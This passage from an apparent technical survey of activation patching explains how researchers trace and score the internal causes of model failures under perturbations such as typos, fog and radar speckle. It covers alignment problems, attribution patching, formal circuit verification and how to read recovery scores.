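Rathi and Yu applied the method to adversarial images and GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. They restored one convolutional filter at a time, which required a separate pass for each filter and limited them to 256 images. In each image, one filter stood out, recovering about 20% of the lost logit difference on average. But this filter varied between images, with 184 different ones across the 256, so the network had no single weak point to repair. Nearly all of these filters were in the later layers, which Rathi and Yu take as evidence that the early layers process clean and attacked images similarly. Alternatively, the attack may change many early filters slightly, with the harm becoming concentrated in individual filters only near the output. Restoring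 whole early layers would help to distinguish these explanations.

A photograph taken in real fog has no exact clean counterpart, so patching experiments mostly use artificial corruptions. Cropping and rotation start from a clean image but move its contents, so a patch would replace one part of the scene with another.

### When the tokens no longer line up

Typos cause the same problem in text. When "young" is mistyped as "youneg", one token becomes two, so every later word shifts by one position and copying activations by position patches one word's activation into another. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) found that typos at a 40% rate lengthened the input to BERT by about 29%.

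The simplest remedy is to use only perturbations that keep the number of tokens fixed. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied six kinds of text perturbation in GPT-2 but patched only two, random token replacement and token shuffling. Restoration helped most in heads whose weights favour copying the tokens they attend to. The rank correlation between this copying tendency and recovery was 0.74 for replacement and 0.60 for shuffling. It is unknown whether the same heads matter for typos, because the method excluded typos. Typos that happen to preserve the token count could be patched, but they may be unusually mild, and the misspelled word can still split in different places from the original.

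Another option is to lengthen the clean input, as Tsuji and colleagues did with their control texts, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". All the later words then line up, but the clean run now contains an unnatural split, which may itself disturb the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses padding tokens to give two runs equal length, but padding alone doesn't make the words correspond.

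Patching can also be limited to positions that correspond between the two runs. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) compares the same question in two languages. It patches only positions such as the last or next-to-last token, and uses a multiple-choice format so that these have the same role in both runs. This approach works well for late layers but misses whatever happens at a misspelled word, where the early effects are likely to be.

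Word-level alignment keeps those positions by matching words instead of token positions. Suppose the clean run has the tokens "a", "young" and "swan", and the perturbed run has "a", "you", "neg" and "swan". The experimenter copies the activation for "young" onto "neg", the last piece of the misspelled word. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the first position at which the whole word is available. However, "you" remains perturbed and later heads can still draw on it, so a weak recovery may mean only that the patch was incomplete. "Swan" also receives an activation from one position earlier in the clean run.

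Pooling combines the tokens of a word, usually by averaging. Tsuji and colleagues averaged activations over a word's tokens, but only to compare neurons. Writing such an average into a run is riskier, because it discards the differences between the tokens and may produce an activation that the network never computes by itself. It is safer to average the patching scores, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does in studying how language models count letters. The study patches individual positions, then averages the results over the regions before, at and after the target word. This makes prompts of different lengths comparable but loses detail within each region, and it doesn't determine which activation to copy where.

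### Following an effect through a later component

Path patching limits the direct effect of a patch to one later component, the receiver, whereas an ordinary patch can affect everything downstream. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can subtract the perturbed output of the patched component (the sender), add its clean output, and give the altered stream only to the receiver. Other components still read the sender's perturbed output, and the receiver's new output then passes through the rest of the network.

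Heimersheim and Nanda restore individual paths to separate two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through a later head B. In the other, A also affects the output directly, and B strengthens or weakens the signal. Restoring the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement. In the Nobel example, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize".

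Path patching takes a lot of compute because it tests pairs of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. Researchers therefore usually use path patching only on the few components that an ordinary sweep has identified.

A hold works the other way round. Path patching opens one route and closes the rest, while a hold closes one route and leaves the rest open. The experimenter restores component A in the perturbed run but fixes a later component B at its value from the original perturbed run. If A's benefit depends on a change in B, some of the benefit disappears. Singh and Krishna measure the loss as

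share removed = (score with restoration − score with restoration and hold) / (score with restoration − perturbed score)

Suppose accuracy is 50% in the perturbed run, 70% after restoring A, and 62% after restoring A while holding B. Holding B removes 8 of the 20 percentage points gained, or 40% of the gain.

An attention head has a pattern (how much each token draws on the others) and value vectors (the information the head moves). Holding the pattern fixed while the values change, and then doing the reverse, also shows which of the two the recovery depends on.

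If the share removed is zero, B didn't have to change for the repair to work. B may still be essential, because a hold blocks only the change in B and keeps its perturbed contribution. Another component may also have compensated for the missing change. B must be downstream of A, because restoring A can't alter anything earlier or alongside it, so a hold there would have no effect.

### Attribution patching

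Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. Let f(m) be the output when the input is perturbed and component M has the activation m. Without a patch, m is M(a′) and the output is Y(a′). Restoration changes m to M(a). If f is roughly a straight line between these two values, then

f(M(a)) ≈ f(M(a′)) + (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M

and subtracting the perturbed output gives

effect of restoration ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M

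The gradient ∂Y/∂M, measured in the perturbed run, is how fast the score changes as each number in M's activation changes. The dot means multiplying each difference by its gradient and adding the results. To estimate injection, the experimenter reverses the sign of the difference and takes the gradient in the clean run.

A single backward pass yields the gradients for all components. The sweep needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, so the approximation uses about 1/30,000 of the compute.

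The approximation suits small changes. Nanda compared it with exact patching in GPT-2 small and found it good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which it can miss an important component:

- **Saturation.** Attention weights level off near 0 and 1, where the gradient is almost zero. Suppose a weight follows the standard S-shaped curve and a patch moves its input from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the slope at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.015.
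- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. The true effect is 0.1. If the estimate of the second part is off by just 0.1, the total can come out as zero.

AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights exactly before applying the approximation. To counter cancellation, it also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time.

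Attribution patching may be least reliable on the failures that robustness researchers most want to explain. Garg and Beck measured how well a linear prediction from the clean run matched the actual effect of moving a layer's state all the way to its corrupted value. The errors were several times larger for inputs on which the model failed than for those on which it recovered. This is only indirect evidence about attribution patching on heads or neurons, because Garg and Beck moved the state of a whole layer at one position.

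For these reasons, researchers use attribution patching mainly to choose candidates. They rank all components by estimated effect and patch the top ones exactly, as Singh and Krishna did before testing their neurons on new scenes. Exact patching identifies components whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any that ranked too low to be tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

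### From sampled perturbations to proofs

Even exact patching tests only the perturbations that the experimenter tries, so it can miss a component that is decisive only under an untested one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a proof that covers every perturbation within a bound.

They look for a circuit, a subset of components that reproduces the network's output when everything outside it has substitute activations. Their search begins with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, starting near the output. A removal stands if the correct class's logit stays within a set tolerance of its original value. They compare three kinds of substitute:

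- **Zero patching** sets the removed components to zero.
- **Mean patching** sets them to their average over 100 training images.
- **Provably robust patching** allows them any combination of activations that some image within the bound would produce.

The third scheme covers infinitely many cases, so a finite number of runs cannot check them all. Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network. One receives any image within the bound and supplies the activations outside the circuit, while the other runs the circuit on the original image. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then tries to prove that the logit always stays within the tolerance.

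Their CIFAR-10 network has 72 filters. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.03, and the tolerance was 0.1 logits. They then checked all the finished circuits against the same bound:

| Scheme | Average circuit size | Circuits that hold for every perturbation | Average search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero patching | 65.1 filters | 46.4% | 0.1 seconds |
| Mean patching | 64.1 filters | 33.3% | under 0.1 seconds |
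| Provably robust patching | 65.6 filters | 100% | about 90 minutes |

The first two percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Among the cases it settled, just over half of the zero-patching circuits and two-thirds of the mean-patching circuits failed within the bound. In this example, the proof does little to narrow down which filters matter, since the circuits keep about 65 of the 72.

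In mediation analysis terms, the proof limits the effect of injecting perturbed activations into all the filters outside the circuit at once. While the circuit's own input stays clean, the injection changes the correct class's logit by at most 0.1 for any perturbation within the bound.

Hadad and colleagues also certify a second property, in which the input to the circuit varies and the removed filters stay at zero. With a bound of 0.015 and a much looser tolerance of 2 logits, the certified circuits averaged about 19 filters. Circuits checked only on the sample images averaged about 16 filters, and the property held throughout the bound for 46.5% of them.

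Both certificates cover only agreement between the circuit and the full network, so if a perturbation causes the network to make an error, a circuit with the second certificate may make the same one. The proofs also cover only small changes to each pixel, so they don't apply to heavy fog or typing errors. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, and for those, researchers still have to rely on patching with sampled perturbations.

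## How mediation scores are calculated and read

Researchers usually divide the effect of an intervention by the effect of the perturbation, because a restoration that recovers 20 points of accuracy is a large repair if the perturbation removed 25 points and a small one if it removed 80. The result is a ratio of two measured differences, not a percentage of a mechanism. It can be negative or exceed 1, and it becomes erratic when the perturbation did little harm.

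### Five scores

Suppose that a model's accuracy is 90% on clean inputs and 50% on perturbed ones, and that restoring a component raises the second figure to 70%. The recovery score is the share of the corruption drop that the restoration wins back:

recovery score = (restored − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed) = (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5

The injection score is the share of the drop that injection reproduces in the clean run. If injecting the component's perturbed activation lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 60%, then

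injection score = (clean − injected) / (clean − perturbed) = (90 − 60) / (90 − 50) = 0.75

The injection score minus the recovery score is the interaction as a share of the total effect, which is 0.25 here.

The hold score, called the "share removed" in the previous section, is the fraction of a restoration's gain that disappears under a hold. It is easy to misread as a fraction of the corruption drop. In the radar model, Singh and Krishna found that holding part of three later heads removed 37.4% of a restoration's gain. That gain was 45.1% of the drop, so the lost gain equaled about 17% of the drop.

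The flip rate in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) is the share of failures that become correct answers after a restoration. A failure here is a question that a language model answers correctly in its clean form but wrongly when it contains typing errors or similar damage.

The frozen-layer ratio comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. They change part of an input and measure how far the encoder's output moves, which is the total effect. Then they freeze one layer at its clean activations, make the same change, and measure how far the output still moves, which is the remaining effect:

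frozen-layer ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect

Freezing a layer at its clean activations during a perturbed run is the same operation as restoring it, so the frozen-layer ratio equals the recovery score if the output is a single number and the effects keep their signs. Roy and colleagues measure distances, which have no sign, so their version of the ratio can't exceed 1. If an output overshoots its clean value by 20% of the drop, the recovery score is 1.2 but their ratio is 0.8.

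| Score | 0 | 1 | Negative | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Restoration changes nothing | Clean performance returns | Restoration does harm | Performance ends up better than clean |
| Injection | Injection changes nothing | Injection reproduces the whole drop | Injection improves performance | Injection does more harm than the perturbation |
| Hold | The gain survives in full | The gain disappears | The gain grows | Performance falls below the perturbed level |
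| Flip rate | No failure becomes correct | Every failure becomes correct | Impossible | Impossible |
| Frozen-layer ratio | The full effect remains | No effect remains | The effect grows | Impossible with distances |

For recovery and injection, these readings assume that the perturbation lowered performance. For a hold, they assume that the restoration raised it.

The flip rate can't be negative because it doesn't count answers that the patch breaks. Suppose a perturbation breaks 40 of 100 correct answers. A patch that repairs 10 of the 40 and breaks 10 of the other 60 leaves accuracy unchanged, so the recovery score is 0, but the flip rate is 25%. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both the share of initially wrong answers that become correct and the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

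A flip may also show only that the patch copied a finished answer from the donor. In a restoration, the donor is the clean version of the same input, so both runs have the same right answer, and a late patch can copy it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which examines errors in vision-language models, uses donors whose right answer differs from the recipient's. It counts a flip only if the patched model gives the recipient's right answer, which copying the donor's answer can't produce.

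The right baseline for a mediation score is sometimes above 0. When Labiosa and colleagues patched random noise into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 20.5% of its failures became correct. Restoring all layers at once repaired 85.0%, so scores for this model are better read against a range of about 20 to 85% than 0 to 100%.

### Why 0.6 is not 60% of the mechanism

A recovery score of 0.6 means that restoring one component, while everything upstream and alongside it stays perturbed, recovers 60% of the average drop. The other components' scores need not add up to the remaining 40%. In the same Qwen model, restorations in the early, middle and late thirds of the network repaired 73.1%, 71.1% and 42.3% of failures, which add up to 186.5%.

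The effects of separate interventions can also sum to less than the effect of making them together. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* examines AION-1, which estimates a galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light, a guide to its distance) from brightness measurements and an image. One attention head in the first block matters greatly for this task. Zeroing the head's output only at the central patches of the image reproduced 3.0% of the effect of zeroing it at every patch, and zeroing it only at the outer patches reproduced 41.9%. The two sets of patches cover the whole image, but their separate effects sum to only 44.9% of the joint effect.

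A score of 1 may result from the network's architecture alone. If an experimenter restores everything that later layers take as input, those layers repeat the clean computation and the score must be 1. Restoring the whole residual stream at every position does this at any layer, so a 12-layer transformer has at least 12 places where restoration gives a score of 1, and the damage need not have begun at any of them.

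This guarantee covers a single forward pass. A model that writes a long answer runs through its layers again for every new token, and each layer uses stored information about the prompt. Restoring the prompt's activations at one layer leaves the stored information from earlier layers perturbed, so the score can be below 1. Restoring all layers should still recover the clean answer, and Labiosa and colleagues use this to check their procedure. Restoring all layers repaired 100% of failures in one model but only 60% in another, and they treat results as confirmed only where it repaired at least 80%.

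Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a recovery score of 1 can also be misleading because some heads consistently lower performance. Suppose that ten heads each add 1 to the logit difference and five each subtract 1, for a net contribution of 5. Restoring any five of the helpful heads gives a recovery score of 1, and restoring all ten gives 2. An experimenter who stopped at a score of 1 would miss the other five helpful heads and all five harmful ones.

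An average score also doesn't show how recovery varies across inputs. A score of 0.6 could mean that every input recovers 60% of its loss or, if all inputs lose the same amount, that 60% of them recover completely and the rest not at all. The second pattern suggests that the perturbation causes the loss through different parts of the network for different inputs.

### When the drop is small

Suppose a perturbation lowers one image's score by 0.8 and another's by 0.02, and a restoration then raises the first score by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.04.

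| | Drop | Change after restoration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Image 2 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −2 |
| Mean | 0.41 | +0.18 | −0.75 |

The mean of the two ratios is −0.75, which suggests that the restoration does serious harm, but dividing the mean change by the mean drop gives 0.18 / 0.41 = 0.44, which suggests a useful repair.

Both calculations are correct, but they weight the images differently. The mean of the ratios weights them equally, even though the second image had almost nothing to recover. Its drop was only 0.02, so a trivial change of −0.04 becomes a ratio of −2. The ratio of the means weights each image by its drop, so the first image gets about 98% of the weight.

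The ratio of the means is the best score to report for how much of the damage a restoration undoes, since it is the total recovery divided by the total damage. Singh and Krishna calculate their scores this way. However, heavily damaged images dominate the result, which hides the harm to the second image. Reporting the share of images that got worse, or plotting each image's change against its drop, shows this harm.

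Pooling also fails if the average drop is close to zero. Singh and Krishna therefore decided before the experiment to test restoration only where speckle lowered the correlation between the true and reconstructed scenes by at least 0.05. Setting this minimum afterwards would let an experimenter exclude whichever images spoil the result. The drop was only 0.02 for unaltered satellite images, so they did not test restoration on them.

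### Clipping

Some researchers clip scores, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In the example above, clipping would change the image ratios to 0.5 and 0, and their mean from −0.75 to 0.25. The clipped mean has no clear interpretation and hides the small denominator that caused the extreme ratio, even though it looks more reasonable.

Clipping negative scores to 0 also makes noise look like recovery. If a component has no effect and its measured score is +0.2 on half of the inputs and −0.2 on the other half, the mean is 0 before clipping and 0.1 after it.

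Roy and colleagues count how many of their frozen-layer ratios fall outside the range from 0 to 1 before clipping them. They use this count to measure interaction, reasoning that the ratio always stays in range in a perfectly linear network. They trained 75 variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Four of the datasets were tables, such as credit records, and one contained simple images. The count was zero for every model, so they concluded that the encoders behaved almost linearly.

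The design of the encoders explains the result better. Like the concept bottleneck models, they have no bypass, so freezing any layer blocks the whole change and the ratio is 1, however nonlinear the layers are. Roy and colleagues give the same explanation for their separate finding that the ratios were close to 1 for every layer and every group of input features. Because the ratio has to be 1 in these models, it can't be used to detect an interaction or to compare how much each layer matters.

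In networks with a bypass, the count of out-of-range scores can miss an interaction or suggest one that isn't there. The earlier toy output 2M + B + MB has an interaction, but its recovery score is 2/4 = 0.5 and its injection score is 3/4 = 0.75, both in range. The output 3M − 2B has no interaction, but its scores leave the range because M and B have opposite effects on the output. Its clean output is 1, its perturbed output is 0, and restoring M gives 3, so the recovery score is 3. The frozen-layer ratio, which uses distances, is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. Comparing the restoration and injection scores tests for interaction directly, but the scores must be unclipped.

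### Accuracy, probability or logit difference

The choice of output measure can change a recovery score substantially. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and its logit difference (also called the logit margin) is +4 on the clean input and −4 on the perturbed one. The table shows the recovery score for two possible results of a restoration.

| Logit difference after restoration | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability | Recovery in accuracy |
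|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1 |

Restoring the second component has a somewhat larger effect than restoring the first, but measured by accuracy, the first has no effect and the second produces a full recovery. Probability also exaggerates the difference, though less severely.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of metric affects patching results in GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As they patched successively later layers, the rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15 and its probability at around layer 17. The log probability levelled off after layer 17 because it can hardly rise once the right answer is by far the most likely. Someone who saw only the rank or probability curve might look for a special mechanism at the jump, even though the logit difference had risen only modestly.

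They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finding, since whether the model answers correctly is often what ultimately matters. For robustness, it makes sense to report both accuracy and the logit difference, because the drop in accuracy on corrupted inputs is usually what needs explaining.

Removing the sign from a measure loses information too. Garg and Beck report the average absolute change in the correct answer's logit for each restored position. This average shows where restoration has large effects, but not how much of the damage it undid, because an increase and a decrease of the same size count equally. Random changes also add up instead of cancelling out.

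### How much the results vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much mediation scores and the circuits researchers build from them depend on the choice of data. They scored edges, the connections from one component to another. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact injection effect of every edge on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used an edge version of attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

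An average can still be reliable with variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. The variation becomes a problem when a method uses a cutoff to decide which edges belong to the circuit, because a small change in score can move an edge across it.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing examples at random from the existing dataset and allowing repeats. They drew 100 such datasets, used each to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three language models and three tasks. Two circuits of 20 edges with that overlap share about 14.

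Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more (0.790), as did circuits from paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. The higher overlap for new datasets is still puzzling, because they also contain sampling noise, which the bootstrap is supposed to imitate.

Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. In one model and task, a 10-edge circuit from one group of settings shared only 3 edges with a 28-edge circuit from another, although each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs. The difference in size explains only part of this mismatch, because the larger circuit lacked 7 of the smaller one's 10 edges.

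The most relevant test for robustness added random noise to the token embeddings at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between them varied most at around 0.2. Different components may therefore mediate the effects of light and heavy fog, so a report of a score for "fog" should include the severity.

Most of these results use approximate scores because exact ones were computationally feasible only in GPT-2 small. The Jaccard index also weights every edge equally, so it could be low even if the strong edges are stable and only the weak ones vary. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

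### What to report with a score

**Held-out data.** The best score out of many is usually too high, because the component with that score tends to have a large positive random error as well as a large effect. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would still average about 0.13. Among the model's 36,864 neurons, it would average about 0.21. Choosing the component on one set of inputs and measuring its score on another avoids this bias. Singh and Krishna chose their 64 neurons on one set of scenes, using a rule that aimed for a recovery of about 40%. On five new sets of scenes, the recovery was between 43.8% and 45.1%. The same precaution applies to choosing the layer, the number of neurons and the subgroup of inputs.

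*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that patching repaired 43 of 60 failures in a Llama model, 3 of 60 in a Mistral model and none of 60 in a Qwen model. Standard 95% confidence intervals for these repair rates are roughly 59 to 81%, 2 to 14% and 0 to 6%. Llama's rate is clearly higher than the other two, but the difference between Mistral and Qwen could be due to chance.

The interval also has to reflect the number of independent inputs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patches language models while they complete rhyming verse. For one model, the peak score was 0.48, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The experiment had 100 runs, but they came from five pairs of prompts, and the interval is wide because the bootstrap resampled whole pairs. Treating the runs as independent would have made the result look more precise than it was. For a ratio such as the recovery score, each bootstrap draw should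 include both the numerator and the denominator, as in the radar study, because the drop in the denominator is also uncertain.

**Control components.** An intervention can change the output simply because it disturbs the network. The astronomy study shows how large this effect can be. Zeroing the important head in AION-1's first block made the redshift estimates much worse, and the question was whether the harm passed through later heads. The researchers ranked all 144 heads by estimated effect and zeroed the leading candidates outside the first block, which left four suspects. They then zeroed the first head again while freezing the four suspects at their clean outputs, and calculated

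mediated fraction = 1 − (effect with the four frozen) / (effect with nothing frozen)

This is a hold score that uses damage in place of gain. For the dustiest fifth of the galaxies, freezing the suspected heads gave a score of 0.030 (interval −0.006 to 0.064). Freezing four control heads from the same blocks, chosen for their small estimated effects, gave −0.041 (interval −0.051 to −0.032), so heads that should hardly matter shifted the result by about as much as the suspected ones. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* concludes that the suspected heads don't carry most of the effect. Measured from the controls instead of from zero, they might carry about 7%, which supports the same conclusion. The rest could pass through MLPs, through many weaker heads, or straight along the residual stream.

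Singh and Krishna also used the radar model to classify land cover. Restoring clean activations across the whole first MLP recovered 21.9% of the drop that speckle caused, while injecting the MLP's speckled activations into clean runs reproduced 100.4% of the drop. Both scores are needed to see that corrupting this layer's output is enough to do the full harm, but that repairing it achieves little while the speckled signal still travels around it.

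## Responding to a perturbation, carrying its effect, and being the place to repair

A researcher who asks which component is responsible for a failure may mean the component that changed most, the one whose change harmed the output, or the one where a fix would work. These can be three different components.

A component responds to a perturbation if its activation changes, and its sensitivity is the size of that change. It carries the damage if changing its activation changes the output, which researchers test with restoration and injection. It is a good place to repair if a correction there would help in deployment, where the correction must work from the perturbed input alone because the clean input isn't available. The correction must also do little harm when the input is clean, because a deployed system usually can't tell which inputs are perturbed.

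Suppose that noise raises neuron A's activation by 50 on every image, but no later component uses it. Noise also raises neuron B's activation by 5 on half of the images and lowers it by 5 on the other half, and these changes cause all the errors. A's activation changes ten times as much as B's but causes none of the errors. Restoring B's clean activation on each image corrects them all. But B is hard to repair without the clean images, because its average change is zero. Always adding 5 would fix the half where noise lowered B's activation and double the change in the other half.

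### Neurons that react to speckle

Singh and Krishna tested reaction and damage separately in SARMAE, a model that learned to fill in the hidden parts of radar images. They used artificial scenes of simple edges, stripes and blocks. The model sees 49 of a scene's 196 patches, and its score is the correlation between its reconstruction of the hidden patches and the truth. On one set of 72 scenes, speckle lowered this correlation from 0.951 to 0.678.

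To find neurons that react to speckle, they recorded the responses of all 36,864 MLP neurons in the encoder to 4,200 images, which included speckle, other kinds of noise and noise-free scenes. Among the strongest responders, they identified 38 neurons that responded more to speckle than to similar patterns. They then moved speckle's brightness values onto the spatial pattern of a different texture. At a fine grain, 37 of the 38 neurons still responded strongly. These neurons therefore mainly track speckle's skewed distribution of brightness values, which has a long tail of very dark pixels, rather than its spatial arrangement.

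Selectivity was a poor guide to damage. Restoring the 36 neurons that stayed selective when most of the image was hidden gave the −2.5% recovery reported earlier. To find a better target, Singh and Krishna restored one whole MLP at a time. The first MLP had the largest effect, with about 80% recovery. They ranked its 3,072 neurons by attribution patching and tried sets of 8, 16, 32 and so on until one recovered more than half as much as the whole layer. This gave the set of 64 neurons, about 2% of the layer, that recovered 44.1% on new scenes. None of the 64 is among the 36 selective neurons.

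Sensitivity (how much a neuron changes under speckle) was a much better guide than selectivity (how specifically it responds to speckle). On another set of new scenes, the 64 neurons in the first MLP that changed most under speckle recovered 29.1%, compared with 44.7% for the attribution-ranked set and at most 5.1% for three random sets. A neuron that responds specifically to speckle may carry information about the noise, but reconstruction requires information about the scene.

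Results with different donor activations support this explanation. To test whether restoring the 64 neurons helped simply because it was a large change, Singh and Krishna compared clean activations from the correct scene with clean activations from another scene of the same type. They scaled the two changes to the same size at every token. Recovery was 44.4% with the correct scene and −20.2% with the wrong one. Setting the neurons to their average clean activations was worse still, at −34.4%. Activations that are merely typical of clean images don't help, because the neurons have to carry the right content.

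The 64 neurons also matter without speckle. Setting them to their average on clean scenes lowered the correlation by 0.042, while doing the same to comparable control sets lowered it by at most 0.002. Restoring them also recovered 33 to 38% of the drop caused by two other noise textures. They seem to be neurons that the model ordinarily uses to represent scenes and that speckle happens to disrupt.

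Most of the selective neurons are in later layers, so restoring the 64 could have worked by moving the selective neurons towards their clean values. To test this, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 while holding all 36 selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the gain remained. Holding the value vectors of three attention heads in the decoder, which draws the hidden patches, removed about 37% of the gain, while holding the same heads' attention patterns removed only 0.3%. The recovery therefore depends partly on the information these heads move and hardly at all on where they attend.

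However, the selective neurons can do harm in some tasks. When Singh and Krishna used the same encoder to classify land cover, injecting speckled activations into the 38 selective neurons reproduced 31.7% of the drop in performance. Restoring them recovered 4.8%, with an interval that includes zero. For reconstruction, the evidence against a role for these neurons comes from restoration and hold experiments, so it leaves open whether injecting their noisy activations into a clean run would do harm there too.

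The best site for restoration also depends on the model. In a similar model trained on ordinary photographs, restoration worked best in the third MLP, although injection still did the most harm in the first.

### Where text perturbations grow

Labiosa and colleagues compared reaction, damage and repair layer by layer in five language models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics problems. They used six perturbations: typing and scanning errors in 5% of characters; altered spacing, altered letter case and speech-like spelling in 10% of characters; and homophones (such as "their" for "there") in 20% of words. In some tests they raised the homophone rate to 40% or 50%.

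Their measure of reaction is the divergence between the clean and perturbed runs at each layer:

divergence at layer L = 1 − cos(average clean state, average perturbed state)

Each state is the layer's activation vector averaged over all the tokens in the text. The divergence is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts with different numbers of tokens, but it hides changes that point in opposite directions at different tokens.

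In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, the divergence was large in the early layers and then shrank, ending 21 to 60% lower than it started. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it started small and generally grew towards the output. With homophones, however, the divergence in these three models ended 35 to 40% lower than it started.

The divergence grew more steeply across layers in larger models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the last third of the layers by the average in the first third. In Qwen2.5, this ratio rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. In Llama models, it rose from 2.08 at 1 billion to 5.29 at 8 billion, although these two models come from different releases.

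A model can show more divergence near the output than another and still make fewer errors. On three other kinds of typing error, the final divergence was more than four times as large in Llama 3 as in Phi-3.5, but Llama 3 still solved 87 to 90% of the problems it had solved in their clean form, compared with only 60 to 72% for Phi-3.5. Part of the difference in divergence may reflect how each model arranges its activations, so comparing divergence between models requires particular care.

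To find which layers carry the perturbation's effect, Labiosa and colleagues restored one layer at a time and measured the flip rate. Of the five models, only Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 met their requirement that restoring every layer repair at least 80% of failures. Restoration worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5. In Llama 3, it worked best at layer 1 but still helped up to layer 8.

Across layers, the rank correlation between divergence and the benefit of restoration was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama 3. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and causal effect are separate properties. The other models provide little evidence because they failed the 80% check. Their correlations were −0.75 in Mistral, 0.03 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.39 in Gemma 2.

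These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent observations, by the study's estimate. In Llama 3, divergence rises with depth and the benefit of restoration falls, and any two curves with opposite trends have a negative correlation. The decline in benefit may come partly from the procedure, because restoring a later layer leaves more of the stored information about the prompt in its perturbed state.

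The result for Phi-3.5 is harder to interpret. The study describes the model's divergence as largest in the early layers, where restoration also works best, and this overlap should raise the correlation. The comparison of error rates between Llama 3 and Phi-3.5 is simpler evidence that a strong reaction to a perturbation need not do much harm.

### From finding the damage to repairing it

Research on editing facts had already shown that the place where a fact is located in a network is not necessarily the best place to edit it. ROME and MEMIT, two methods from 2022, replace a fact in a language model by editing the weights of early MLP layers. Their developers chose those layers with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores clean activations to see which ones recover the right answer. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work best for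 the facts that tracing locates there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

Hase and colleagues also tried to predict edit success across nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that there was little variation left to explain. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But they found similar results with other editing methods and measures of success.

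One of their variants, "Fact Forcing", resembles a repair for robustness. It keeps the noise on the subject and changes the weights until the model gives the right answer. Tracing results helped predict whether these edits succeeded, which suggests that tracing is more useful when the edit has the same aim as the restoration. Even so, editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

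Labiosa and colleagues ran the corresponding test for text perturbations. They trained small adapters, which add a low-rank correction to a layer's attention weights, in about five neighbouring layers at a time. They used perturbed problems paired with ordinary solutions as training data and kept the rest of the model fixed. The table gives the change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points, compared with the same model without an adapter.

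| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
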